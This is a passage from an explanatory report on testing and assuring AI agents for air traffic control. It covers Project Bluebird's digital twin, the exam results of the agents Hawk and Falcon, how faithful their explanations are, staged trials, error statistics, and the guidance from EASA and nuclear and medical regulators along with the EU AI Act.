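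The project addresses this by giving agents a version of the exam that NATS gives trainee controllers. Trainees take a five-month course called Basic, with about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector named Medway, and are then tested on exercises they have not seen. The course follows requirements from the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator. Over a year of workshops, controllers and instructors adapted it for software. Developers can run their agents on the practice exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises stay hidden.

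This is much closer to the job than a grid world, but it is a simplification. Medway is a training sector, and Basic is only an early stage of a controller's training. Trainees speak to pseudo-pilots over a simulated radio, whereas the agents send instructions through a software interface, so nobody mishears them. Instructors grade trainees on six competencies. The agents' assessment keeps safety, controlling, planning and coordination, but leaves out communication and human factors, such as resilience after a mistake. Coordination is only partly included, because agreements with neighbouring sectors are fixed in advance and the agents do not have to negotiate with those sectors to resolve conflicts.

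These omissions are reasonable when testing whether software can keep aircraft apart. They matter more when testing explanations, because an agent could pass the exam with explanations that nobody has time to use on duty.

### Replaying the trainees' exercises

The college's staff designed each exercise around particular conflicts. If aircraft climbed faster in the twin than in the college's own simulator, a planned conflict could disappear or a new one could arise, and the exam would test something else. To check for such differences, the researchers used logs of trainees' exercises from November 2024 to June 2025. They gave the twin the same starting positions, wind and instructions, and compared the resulting paths with those in the logs.

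Instructors suggested limits of 5 flight levels vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally, below which an error was unlikely to change the conflicts. A flight level is 100 feet, so both limits are half the required separation. These are the results for the three exam exercises:

| Exercise | Trainees' runs | Aircraft within the limits | Average horizontal error | Average vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
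| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 miles | 37 feet |

The limits are quite loose. If two aircraft were each almost 2.5 miles out of place in opposite directions, the distance between them would be wrong by almost 5 miles, enough to hide a conflict. Most errors were far smaller. With errors of 0.25 miles each, the distance would be wrong by at most half a mile. But exercise 3 had both the smallest average horizontal error and the most aircraft outside the limits, so a small average does not rule out large individual errors. The researchers checked those aircraft by hand to confirm that their errors had not created or removed a conflict. Pepper and colleagues made a similar comparison for the 31 practice exercises and found average errors well within the limits in every one.

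This is good evidence that the twin reproduces the college's simulator, but not that either one matches live traffic. The comparison also excluded aircraft given types of instruction that the twin does not yet use. The college's simulated aircraft are more predictable than real ones. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) point out in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that real aircraft drift away from any prediction because controllers do not know details such as each aircraft's weight, an uncertainty that the college's simulations lack.

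### Comparing the twin with real descents

For real sectors, the twin uses a different model of how aircraft fly. It starts with BADA, a standard model of aircraft performance from Eurocontrol, and adjusts thrust, drag and speed to fit past flights in London's airspace. It can calculate a single most likely path or draw random samples from the plausible ones. Pepper and colleagues compared the most likely paths with a week of real traffic in July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft in this airspace, the average errors were:

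| | Twin | BADA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 16.8 knots | 23.0 knots |
| Rate of descent | 566 feet per minute | 1,009 feet per minute |

The twin is clearly better than the standard model, but its errors are still considerable. An aircraft that descended 566 feet per minute faster than predicted would be outside the instructors' 500-foot limit in less than a minute.

The test may also make the model look better than it is. Keane and colleagues say the training data covers July to September 2019, so the test week came from the same summer. They describe setting aside a fifth of the data for testing, but even unseen flights from that summer can't show how the model handles winter weather or new procedures.

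Errors like these can affect explanations as well as advisories. Suppose an agent highlights an aircraft because its predicted path passes too close to another aircraft. If the real aircraft descends at a different rate than predicted, the agent may be highlighting the wrong traffic. Controllers could find the highlighting sensible in training exercises, where aircraft fly as predicted, and then see it fail more often in a real sector.

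### How far instructors agree

Even with perfectly simulated aircraft, the exam would be of little use if the grades depended on who was marking. The researchers therefore asked college instructors to grade 19 runs replayed in the twin, some by trainees and some by agents. Each run lasted about 30 minutes, and at least seven instructors graded it independently.

Spearman's rho measures how similarly two people rank the same runs. It is 1 if their orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The mean across instructors was 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across a whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled the scores at random, they got clearly lower values, so the agreement was not due to chance.

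The second figure adds little to the first. If there are no tied ranks, the two are linked by a formula, where m is the number of instructors:

W = (1 + (m − 1) × mean rho) / m

With seven instructors and a mean rho of 0.59, W would be 0.65, almost exactly the reported value. W is higher than the mean rho partly because it would average about 0.14, rather than 0, if seven instructors graded at random.

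A mean rho of 0.59 is respectable for such a complicated skill, but it still allows considerable disagreement. If we treat it as the reliability of one instructor's grades, a standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.91 for the average of seven. In the exam, however, one instructor observes each run and writes a report, and an assessor then reaches a verdict from the reports. A one-grade change between attempts could therefore reflect a different instructor rather than a better agent.

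The instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees. This is encouraging, since software can control traffic in ways that instructors have never seen from a student. But they were grading how the agents controlled traffic, and instructors who agree that an agent turned an aircraft too late might still disagree about whether the display gave a good reason for the turn.

### Hawk and Falcon take the exam

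The two agents that took the exam work very differently. Hawk follows rules that its developers derived from training materials, interviews with experts and discussions with instructors. Some rules are for keeping aircraft apart, and others are for shortening their routes and getting them to their cruising levels. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and levels, and an optimisation program keeps adjusting these to find safe and efficient plans.

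Both agents did three 30-minute exercises in January 2025. The developers then revised Hawk, which took the exam again in August. The table shows whether the assessor found each competency satisfactory:

| | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | no | no | no | yes |
| Hawk, January | no | no | no | no |
| Hawk, August | no | yes | yes | yes |

A candidate has to be satisfactory in every competency to pass, so neither agent has passed. The written comments were at least as useful to the developers as the grades. In January, the assessor noted three cases in which aircraft under Hawk's control had not reached the levels agreed with the next sector. The developers gave this a higher priority, and in August every aircraft reached its agreed level. Falcon did well on coordination from the start because its developers had required its plans to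 meet the agreed exit.

Hawk's improvement is probably real, but three exercises is a small sample. According to Keane and colleagues, the college has 12 versions of the assessment, yet the agents appear to have been given the same three both times. If so, the developers had read detailed criticism of Hawk's performance on the exercises it would repeat, and some of the improvement might not carry over to new traffic.

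The exam also revealed a problem that a slower test could have missed. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air navigation trade body CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS said the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so it could run in real time. He blamed that agent's failure on processing power rather than its logic. Limited processing power could well explain poor long-term planning, but faster code alone may not earn the agent a satisfactory safety grade. Explanations need to be tested in real time as well.

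### Why keeping aircraft apart was not enough

Falcon's safety was unsatisfactory even though it had no losses of separation in any exercise. Hawk also kept the aircraft apart, but the comments list one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. The course teaches trainees to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if they gave no further instructions. An agent that avoids a loss of separation only because everything goes as predicted does not meet this standard.

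For example, the pilot of an aircraft at 30,000 feet wants to climb to 34,000, and another aircraft will cross its path in four minutes at 32,000. If the first aircraft climbs at 1,000 feet per minute, it will be at 34,000 feet by then, and a simulator would record no loss of separation. But if the first aircraft is heavy and climbs at only 500 feet per minute, the minimum rate in UK airspace, both will be at 32,000 feet when their paths cross. A careful controller would let it climb only to 31,000 feet until the two had passed each other. They would then stay at least 1,000 feet apart however slowly the first one climbed, even if its radio failed.

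A testbed that counts only losses of separation would rate both instructions safe whenever the simulated aircraft climbed fast enough. The twin can also calculate a stricter measure called "technical safety". Keane and colleagues describe this as checking that separation is guaranteed without further intervention, with generous allowance for uncertainty.

The example also reveals a weakness in Cocchioni and colleagues' recommendation to give controllers the separation that an advisory aims for. The display would show 2,000 feet for the risky climb and only 1,000 for the safe one, so a controller who compared the two numbers would choose the wrong instruction. The display should also indicate whether the separation would hold if the aircraft climbed slowly or received no further instructions.

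Mallard, the newer Bluebird agent described in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, has this kind of check built in. Its developers designed it to simulate each possible instruction with different winds, slow responses from pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact, and to accept only plans that remain safe. An explanation could show the controller which of these tests a rejected alternative failed. So far, Mallard has been through only preliminary walkthroughs with controllers and tests in simplified scenarios.

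However, Mallard runs its simulations in Bluebird's twin, and the developers test it in the same twin. If aircraft climbed faster in the twin than in reality, Mallard would accept a dangerous climb, and neither the test nor a replay shown to the controller would reveal the problem. Finding the error would require a comparison with real traffic.

### Controllers look at the agents' reasons

The exam graded the actions of Hawk and Falcon, and in the think-aloud sessions Procter and colleagues examined whether controllers could work out the reasons for those actions. The display circled the aircraft relevant to a selected one, listed the agent's recent instructions and, for Falcon, drew the planned routes. The findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part.

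The circles mean something different for each agent. Hawk marks any aircraft that risks losing separation with the selected one. Falcon also marks aircraft that are relevant to those, and plans for the whole group together. If aircraft A conflicts with B, and B conflicts with C, Falcon can mark C as relevant to A even though the two never come near each other. A controller used to Hawk's display might waste time looking for a conflict between A and C.

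The circles did help controllers diagnose faults. When the faster aircraft was gaining by only 12 knots, the gap was shrinking by one mile every five minutes, so two aircraft 10 miles apart would take 25 minutes to close to 5 miles. Because Hawk had circled the other aircraft, the controllers could tell that Hawk was wrong about the conflict, rather than choosing a poor solution to a real one.

The display was less helpful when Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. The controllers said, "we don't understand why it's still being vectored". The fault was something Hawk had failed to do, which is hard to explain by circling other traffic. Hawk also does not plan beyond its next instruction, so the display could not show what it would do after that. Falcon does plan further ahead, and the controllers saw the benefit of this, but one described the result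 as "a lot to interpret".

Seeing the agents' reasons sometimes lowered the controllers' trust. MAHALO's clearer displays also tended to reduce agreement with advisories, though not significantly. Some loss of trust was probably appropriate, since neither agent had earned a satisfactory safety grade in 2025. But the controllers may have misjudged Hawk's faults. The closing-speed case made Hawk look too cautious, while the assessor's main complaint was that it did not take enough care to ensure separation. A controller who concluded that Hawk errs on the side of caution might check its instructions less carefully. The circles might not correct this impression. If Hawk wrongly predicted that a climb would cause no conflict, it would have no reason to circle the other aircraft, and the display would look reassuring.

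### From claim to evidence

Bluebird's researchers are combining their checks of the twin in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is fit for a stated use. Keane and colleagues begin with the claim that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses", which are training and testing agents. Their argument has four parts, which cover the incoming data, the virtual airspace, the prediction of flight paths, and the connection to the agents.

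Each part depends on the ones before it. For example, the records sometimes list the instruction "descend when ready" as "descend now". If nobody corrected this, even a perfect prediction model would make the simulated aircraft descend too early. The researchers use radar data to measure how long the pilot waited and relabel the instruction if necessary.

The four parts contain 11 main claims, which divide into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. One branch runs as follows:

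1. The twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents.
2. To support this, its predicted flight paths must be accurate and realistic.
3. They must also vary as much as real ones do.
4. In particular, this must be true of descending Boeing 737-800s.
5. As evidence, the researchers compare the airspeeds, descent rates and descent times of simulated and real 737-800s.

For descent times, they report a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.158, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of real and simulated times. With a gap of that size, when half of the real aircraft had finished descending, anywhere from about 34% to 66% of the simulated aircraft could have finished. They also report a Wasserstein distance of 31.8 seconds, which is roughly how far the simulated times would have to shift on average to match the real ones.

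It is still undecided whether this is good enough. Keane and colleagues set no limit beyond which the claim would fail, because they think a suitable limit depends on the type of aircraft and the amount of data. For now, they check whether the distributions appear similar and whether the model is improving. They are much stricter about traffic scenarios written by language models, where they require a perfect score on basic benchmarks, such as including the requested number of aircraft. A strict limit is easier to set when there is an obvious right answer, but errors in how aircraft descend may matter more to a controller.

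An assurance case makes such gaps easy to find. Keane and colleagues write down their assumptions and the reasons for them, and use their case to identify the evidence they still need. They state that they do not yet claim to have assured the twin. Their analysis covers accuracy and fidelity, but excludes the regulatory guidance on safety, security, ethics and explainability.

Despite this exclusion, one of the 11 claims is that agents "can explain their plans with sufficient accuracy and fidelity". The claim covers, for example, whether the display looks familiar to controllers, whether it shows the agent's plan, and whether experts agree that the circled aircraft were relevant. Keane and colleagues expect the assessments of planning to establish that the explanations are valid.

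That evidence would not establish faithfulness, because an expert may agree that a circled aircraft was relevant even if it had no effect on the agent's decision. A good planning grade would not establish it either. In August, the assessor credited Hawk with forward planning because it positioned aircraft early to allow later climbs and descents. This was a fair description of how the traffic moved, but Procter and colleagues report that Hawk plans only its next instruction. Observers can therefore see a longer plan in an agent's behaviour when the software has not made one.

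### Claims about an explanation

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* outlines an assurance case for explainability. It is a case study for the assurance platform that Keane and colleagues used, and describes a hypothetical Bluebird agent that has passed the exam and advises a controller on live traffic. The case study suggests basing the argument on four kinds of evidence: how the agent's rewards shaped its priorities, whether its explanations overload the controller, whether it is operating within tested conditions, and who oversees the trial. It recommends measuring controllers' response times with and without explanations, but does not recommend measuring whether explanations help them reject bad advice.

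The proposal in the table below comes from neither Bluebird nor the case study. It uses the circles around relevant aircraft as an example. The overall claim would be that the circles help controllers reject unsafe advisories without making them reject more of the safe ones.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The circles are faithful | Move a circled aircraft well out of the way and run the agent again | The advisory changes no more often than when an uncircled aircraft moves |
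| Controllers understand them | Ask which aircraft would have to move for the advisory to change | Controllers answer no better than without the circles |
| They improve decisions | Give controllers safe and unsafe advisories, with and without circles | Controllers accept as many unsafe advisories or reject more safe ones |
| The benefit survives realistic work | Repeat the third test with radio, pseudo-pilots and a full workload | The benefit disappears |

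Developers could run the first test without controllers. Pepper and colleagues report that the twin can run simple scenarios up to 200 times faster than real time, so testing thousands of cases would be feasible. The developers would have to keep the random variation in aircraft performance the same in both runs. Otherwise, the advisory might change because an aircraft climbed more slowly rather than because they had moved another one.

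Bluebird already has some realistic errors to use in the third test. Instructors found one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation in Hawk's exercises, and further runs would probably produce more. Controllers could judge a mix of these errors and sound instructions, with the circles shown for half of each. They would need to be able to reject an instruction, which they could not do in the think-aloud sessions.

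The developers should decide what counts as success before they see the results. For example, they might require that, with the circles, controllers reject at least 10 more of every 100 unsafe advisories and at most 2 more of every 100 safe ones. If controllers rejected 60 of every 100 unsafe advisories without the circles and 64 with them, the claim would fail, even if everyone liked the display.

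The fourth test would need the college's simulator or something similar, because the agents' version of the exam has no radio work. According to Aerospace America, Bluebird planned a live shadow trial for 2026. That trial would add real traffic, but it could not replace this test because nobody would act on the advisories.

Hawk and Falcon would each need their own evidence because their circles mean different things. The developers would also have to repeat at least the first test after every major revision. A new rule could change which aircraft affect Hawk's decisions while the display still selected aircraft the old way.

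## Staged trials and the rules that require them

Even if an explanation has helped controllers in a simulator, installing it in a control room straight away would be risky. Developers can limit the risk by introducing it in stages, each closer to normal operations than the last, and stopping if a stage goes badly. The sequence below combines practices from aviation, nuclear power and medicine. No single rule prescribes it, and the stopping points are suggestions.

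| Stage | What it can establish about the explanation | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Offline checks | Whether it is faithful | Removing the highlighted cause rarely changes the advisory |
| Simulation with professionals | Whether they understand it and decide better with it in the simulator | They accept as many unsafe advisories with it as without it, or reject more safe ones |
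| Shadow trial | Whether it stays faithful on live data | It is much less faithful than offline, or the aid makes kinds of error that nobody tested in the simulator |
| Supervised limited use | Whether people understand it and decide better with it at work | A supervisor has to prevent harm from an advisory that the operator accepted |
| Monitoring | Whether the earlier results still hold | Operators accept more wrong advisories than before, or an update changes what drives the advisories |

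Testing in this order saves money as well as reducing risk. Offline checks need no controllers, and there is little point in booking a simulator for an explanation that has failed them.

The simulator also has to be good enough to answer the question being tested. *Evaluation of a Basic Principles SMR Simulator* (Blackett, 2023) describes how researchers at Halden in Norway checked this for a teaching simulator of a small modular reactor. After a small study in which two former operators each looked after three reactors at once, the researchers rated each aspect of the simulator green if it needed at most minor changes, yellow if it needed moderate ones, and red if it needed extensive redesign. The control room layout and the displays were green, but the alarm system was red because it could not present several alarms from several reactors at the same time. Researchers could still have used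 the simulator to test whether operators can read an explanation, but not whether they have time to read it when many alarms go off.

In supervised limited use, the aid might advise on one sector during quiet hours while a second controller watches. The developers would have to show the explanation on randomly chosen shifts and hide it on the others to measure its effect. The second controller should also write down a judgement of each advisory before seeing how the first controller responds. Otherwise, the second controller may step in too early for anyone to learn what the first would have done.

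Monitoring requires good records. In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA recommends recording enough data to analyse long-term trends and to reconstruct how the system and its user interacted before an accident. The record should include any explanation the display showed at the time. If it contains only the advisory and the controller's response, investigators cannot tell whether a misleading explanation contributed to a mistake.

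### Shadow trials and silent trials

A shadow trial, which doctors call a silent trial, tests an aid's advisories on live data. If nobody sees the output, developers can still save the explanations and check whether they are faithful, but they cannot learn whether controllers understand the explanations or make better decisions with them.

According to Keane and colleagues, Project Bluebird was aiming in January 2026 to run the world's first live shadow trial of a sector of airspace, but the team was still developing the digital twin's ability to use a one-way feed of live data. That feed would let the agents see real traffic but not send instructions to it.

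Some advisories will also be difficult to judge in the trial. Suppose an agent would turn an aircraft at 10:02, but the controller on duty solved the conflict at 10:01 by telling the other aircraft to climb. Nobody will see what the turn would have led to. The researchers could simulate it in the twin, but the result would again depend on how accurately the twin predicts the aircraft's movements. Disagreement with the controller does not prove the agent wrong either, since there are often several safe solutions.

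Silent trials are easier to interpret when an aid makes a diagnosis, because doctors can later find out whether it was right. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. The model's AUC had been 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of patients. The trial exposed the problem before any doctor had acted on the bad predictions, as it was meant to, but it did not show whether doctors would have noticed them.

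Developers could get more from a shadow trial by having off-duty controllers watch live traffic in another room, with the aid and its explanations on their screens, and say which advisories they would accept. This would test how well controllers understand the explanations with real traffic, and could reveal explanations that take too long to read. But their decisions would have no consequences, and the situation would stop matching their plans as soon as the controller on duty did something else.

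A shadow trial can also supply real errors, along with the explanations the aid gave, to replay in a simulator. If experts judged 50 of the aid's 5,000 advisories wrong, the developers would have 50 errors to replay and an estimated error rate of 1%.

### How many wrong advisories a test needs

Serious mistakes should be rare, which makes it hard to prove that they are rare enough. Suppose the developers want to show that controllers accept fewer than 1 in 1,000 wrong advisories. They present *n* wrong advisories, and controllers reject them all. If the true chance of accepting one is *p*, the probability of this result is:

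(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher value would make such a clean result even less likely. For small values of *p*, the answer is close to:

p = 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, the developers therefore need to test about 3,000 wrong advisories and have controllers accept none. If controllers accept one, the number rises to about 4,700.

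If 1% of the aid's advisories are wrong, controllers would have to judge about 300,000 advisories to encounter 3,000 wrong ones. Developers can shorten the test by planting errors. The last column assumes that each controller judges 20 advisories an hour:

| Share of advisories that are wrong | Advisories needed | Controller-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300,000 | 15,000 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 1,500 |
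| 25% | 12,000 | 600 |
| 50% | 6,000 | 300 |

Even 300 hours may not be enough, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent. If ten controllers each judge 300 wrong advisories, a controller who overlooks one kind of error will probably overlook it again. Statisticians describe this similarity by a correlation between one person's responses. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 3,000 cases would contain about as much information as 188 independent ones:

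3,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.05) ≈ 188

The upper bound would then be about 1.6%. Recruiting more controllers and giving each fewer cases would be better.

A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. If controllers accepted exactly 1 in 1,000 wrong advisories, they would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without accepting one. To have a 90% chance, they would have to accept only about 1 in 28,000.

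People are unlikely to be that reliable. In the mock intensive-care ward, doctors failed to stop 17% of the unsafe recommendations, although the researchers had made the doses extreme. At that rate, a dozen wrong recommendations would usually be enough to produce at least one failure. A developer who needs a very low rate of harm should therefore not rely on the explanation alone. If 1% of advisories are wrong and controllers accept 17% of those, they will accept about 1.7 wrong advisories in every 1,000 issued. Halving the aid's error rate would halve that number if controllers stayed equally alert.

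Testing whether an explanation helps takes far fewer cases than precisely estimating the rate of very rare mistakes, and is feasible in a simulator even if that estimate is not. Suppose controllers accept 20% of wrong advisories without the explanation and 10% with it. A test with about 200 independent wrong advisories in each condition would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Why planted errors can mislead

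People tend to miss rare things more often than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

Looking for a tool in a picture is very different from judging an air traffic advisory, so we cannot apply these figures to controllers. But if controllers showed a similar effect, a simulator test in which half the advisories were wrong would underestimate by a factor of about four how many errors they miss. At least some of the extra 14,700 controller-hours in the table would then be useful.

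Planting errors could also distort the apparent benefit of an explanation, in a direction that is hard to predict. Controllers who expect frequent errors may read every explanation carefully, which would make the explanations look more useful than they would be at work. Or they may check every advisory so thoroughly that the explanations add nothing.

Testing separate groups at error rates of, say, 5% and 25% would help. If the explanation reduced accepted errors by about the same proportion in both groups, the developers would have more reason to expect a benefit at 1%. If the benefit was much smaller in the 5% group, they should assume it could disappear in normal use.

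Planting errors during live use would be a more realistic test. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, but a screener who misses one harms nobody. Developers of air traffic aids should keep planted errors in the simulator, because a controller who accepts a wrong advisory may turn a real aircraft towards another one. Controllers already return to simulators for training, and a few wrong advisories in each session could show whether they were becoming less careful.

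### Four approaches to evidence

Four documents show how differently regulators and researchers approach these tests. Only one, the EU AI Act, is law. EASA's concept paper and NUREG-0711 are guidance from regulators. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use NUREG-0711 to review how companies have designed control rooms around their operators. DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision aids.

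| | Status | What it covers | Evidence about explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper | Guidance | Machine learning in aviation | Whether they have suitable qualities, such as clarity and timeliness |
| NUREG-0711 | Guidance | Reactor control rooms | Crews' performance with the whole control room |
| DECIDE-AI | Voluntary reporting guideline | Early clinical studies | How users responded to the aid |
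| EU AI Act | Law, with the main high-risk requirements not yet in application | High-risk AI systems | Whether people can interpret and oversee the system |

None of the four documents explicitly requires developers to compare decisions made with and without explanations. Unless a reviewer asked for that comparison, an aid could satisfy every document that applies to it even if its explanations led people to accept more wrong advisories.

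### EASA's guidance on explanations

The concept paper calls explanations for people who use a system at work "operational explainability". It proposes five attributes for them: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Validity is the closest to faithfulness. None of the five measures whether an explanation improves decisions, although an explanation that lacked any of them would probably lead to few better decisions.

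The amount of explanation EASA expects depends on how the system changes the user's work. Level 1A systems add to what the user can see or analyse without changing the operation, and existing guidance on displays is enough for them. Level 1B systems help the user decide, and the developer should identify which outputs need explaining and present the explanations clearly. Level 2 systems also make some decisions or take actions themselves, under human oversight.

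Some simple tools may need explanations more than these levels imply. One of EASA's examples of Level 1A is a conflict probe that uses AI to analyse an aircraft's climb when a controller checks an instruction. If the probe overestimates the climb rate, it could wrongly show that the instruction is safe. Displaying that rate might help the controller catch the mistake, even though the tool has not changed the controller's job.

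The European regulation on air traffic management also has no human-factors requirement for equipment comparable to the one for cockpits. Certification specifications for large aeroplanes require designers to make the flight deck usable and to help crews manage their errors. The air traffic management regulation does require a safety assessment when an organisation changes equipment, procedures or people's roles, but EASA notes that this does not necessarily include a human-factors assessment. For now, EASA refers developers to existing methods from SESAR and Eurocontrol.

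EASA published a notice of proposed amendment in November 2025 with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second notice would follow in 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's paper for a conference of aviation directors in September (EASA, 2026) lists the first notice among the agency's recent work but does not mention a second. The specifications are still a proposal, and the rules for air traffic aids will depend heavily on the contents of the second notice.

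EASA also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper in June 2026. According to the EASA announcement, the new issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which includes rule-based systems. Issue 2 does not cover Hawk, the Bluebird agent that follows hand-written rules, or the reinforcement learning that MAHALO used for its optimal advisories. The wider scope makes sense because a controller needs to know why an aircraft should turn, whichever method produced the advisory.

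The conference paper says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that authorities ask whether the user's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and whether the evidence covers unusual cases. These are sensible questions, and a developer could answer them with the simulator tests described above. But EASA offers the questions as starting points for discussion and does not say what result would be good enough.

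### Validating a whole control room

The nuclear industry has more experience of testing people and equipment together. Trained crews work through realistic scenarios to show that they can run the plant safely with the finished control room, which NUREG-0711 calls integrated system validation. Even here, much of the detail is guidance rather than law. As Ulrich explains, US law requires each plant to have access to a simulator that matches its control room, but the purpose is to train and examine operators. NUREG-0711 is the main guide to using simulators when designing and evaluating changes.

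Leitner and Miller (2022), in *Human Factors Assessment of a new control room system*, describe a validation of this kind at Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish reactor with a digital control room. Their companies ran it independently of the supplier in 2019, after preparations that began in 2015. They used NUREG-0711 as guidance in addition to Finnish regulations and international standards.

Six licensed crews each did two trials in a full-scope simulator. Three crews did each of the four scenarios (one normal operation, one abnormal operation and two emergencies). The trials were planned to last three to six hours, with interruptions such as smoke in the control room, a failure of the electronic manual and calls from the grid operator. Crews did not know which scenario they would get, and promised in writing not to tell the other crews about it.

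The researchers set success criteria in advance for six aspects: task performance, errors, awareness of the situation, communication, coordination and workload. For example, the crew should not cause major damage or leave a serious error undetected and uncorrected. The observers counted an operator's deliberate departure from the manual as a deviation rather than an error. This distinction would be useful for AI aids too, because a controller who rejects an advisory for a good reason has not made a mistake.

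To check awareness, the researchers stopped the simulation three times and sent the crew to another room. There the operators picked the three most relevant readings from a list of six and described their own and their colleagues' next tasks. The same method could test an explanation without letting people look at it while they answer. The questions need careful wording, however, because one operator might describe the next task as "power increase up to 5%" and another as "open valve No. 1", and both could be right.

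The simulator was convincing except in one scenario, where a telephone call was supposed to make the crew evacuate the control room. Some crews wanted to leave very quickly and others did not want to leave at all, partly because they were unsure how dangerous the situation was meant to be. An AI explanation tested at such a moment might appear to fail only because people did not believe in the emergency.

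Before allowing the first fuel into the reactor, the Finnish regulator used the results to help assess whether the plant was ready. However, 12 trials cannot establish that failures are rare. Even if every crew had succeeded and the trials had been independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 22%. Each scenario had three trials, so the bound for any one scenario would have been 63%. The validation was valuable because experts could learn from watching crews deal with a wide range of problems for hours.

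The Olkiluoto study tested a control room, not an AI aid, and it did not isolate the effect of any one display. Crews using an AI aid could pass a similar validation without ever looking at its explanations, thanks to their training, their manuals or each other. A few extra trials with the explanations hidden would at least show whether crews relied on them.

### Early clinical studies

In medicine, the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline covers the stage at which a small number of clinicians first use an AI aid with real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published it in 2022 after consulting a large group of experts. It lists 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones to report, including significant errors, how usable the aid was, how often users agreed with it, and cases in which users changed their minds because of it.

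These details would have made several of the studies in earlier sections much easier to interpret. But DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting. A study could follow it fully and still report that the explanations did nothing, or give every doctor the same explanations and so have no way to measure their effect. DECIDE-AI sets no pass mark, and following it does not authorise anyone to use the aid.

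### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 will require these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override it.

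Neither article prescribes an experiment with users, but Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds they have defined in advance. The share of wrong advisories that operators accept would be a good metric for an aid whose safety depends on human judgement. Under the Act, a developer could choose this metric, and the standards still being written could recommend it.

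These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. It has been in force since 27 July 2026 and sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of electricity.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

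The requirements generally apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Developers may therefore have a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even when a better explanation would make it safer.

Some decision aids may also fall outside the high-risk category. Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to the regulation's introduction, systems meant solely to assist users or optimise performance have no safety function. A developer could describe an aid that finds shorter routes for aircraft that way. But a wrong turn can still endanger people, so the consequences of failure ought to matter more than the developer's description.

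The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to air traffic aids in civil aviation, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA's proposed specifications are part of that process. The UK is outside the EU, so none of these rules apply to Bluebird's trial in London airspace. Keane and colleagues still use EASA's guidance because they expect British rules to be similar.

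### Legal limits on real-world tests

The Act treats simulators and real operations differently. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows that the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a* limits real-world testing to temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". Supervised limited use before an aid goes on the market would clearly count as real-world testing. A shadow trial is harder to classify because it uses live data but nobody uses the advisories for their intended purpose.

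Article 60 sets the conditions for real-world tests of high-risk systems, and the 2026 regulation extended it from Annex III to products such as medical devices. Developers need a testing plan and qualified people to oversee the test. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. A test can normally last up to six months and can be extended once by another six.

The new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests in sectors such as shipping and rail, which have their own product laws. Its aviation entry concerns drones, so it probably does not cover an aid for air traffic controllers. It adopts most of Article 60's conditions but leaves out the one about reversing or disregarding the system's output. The reason may be that nobody can undo a ship's turn once it has begun, but the omission makes the first decision to accept the advice more important.

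A real-world test cannot replace a simulator because of the time limit. If 1% of an aid's advisories were wrong, it would have to give more than 1,600 a day for six months for its users to see 3,000 wrong ones. A smaller trial could still show that nobody has time to read the explanations, which would be reason enough to stop.
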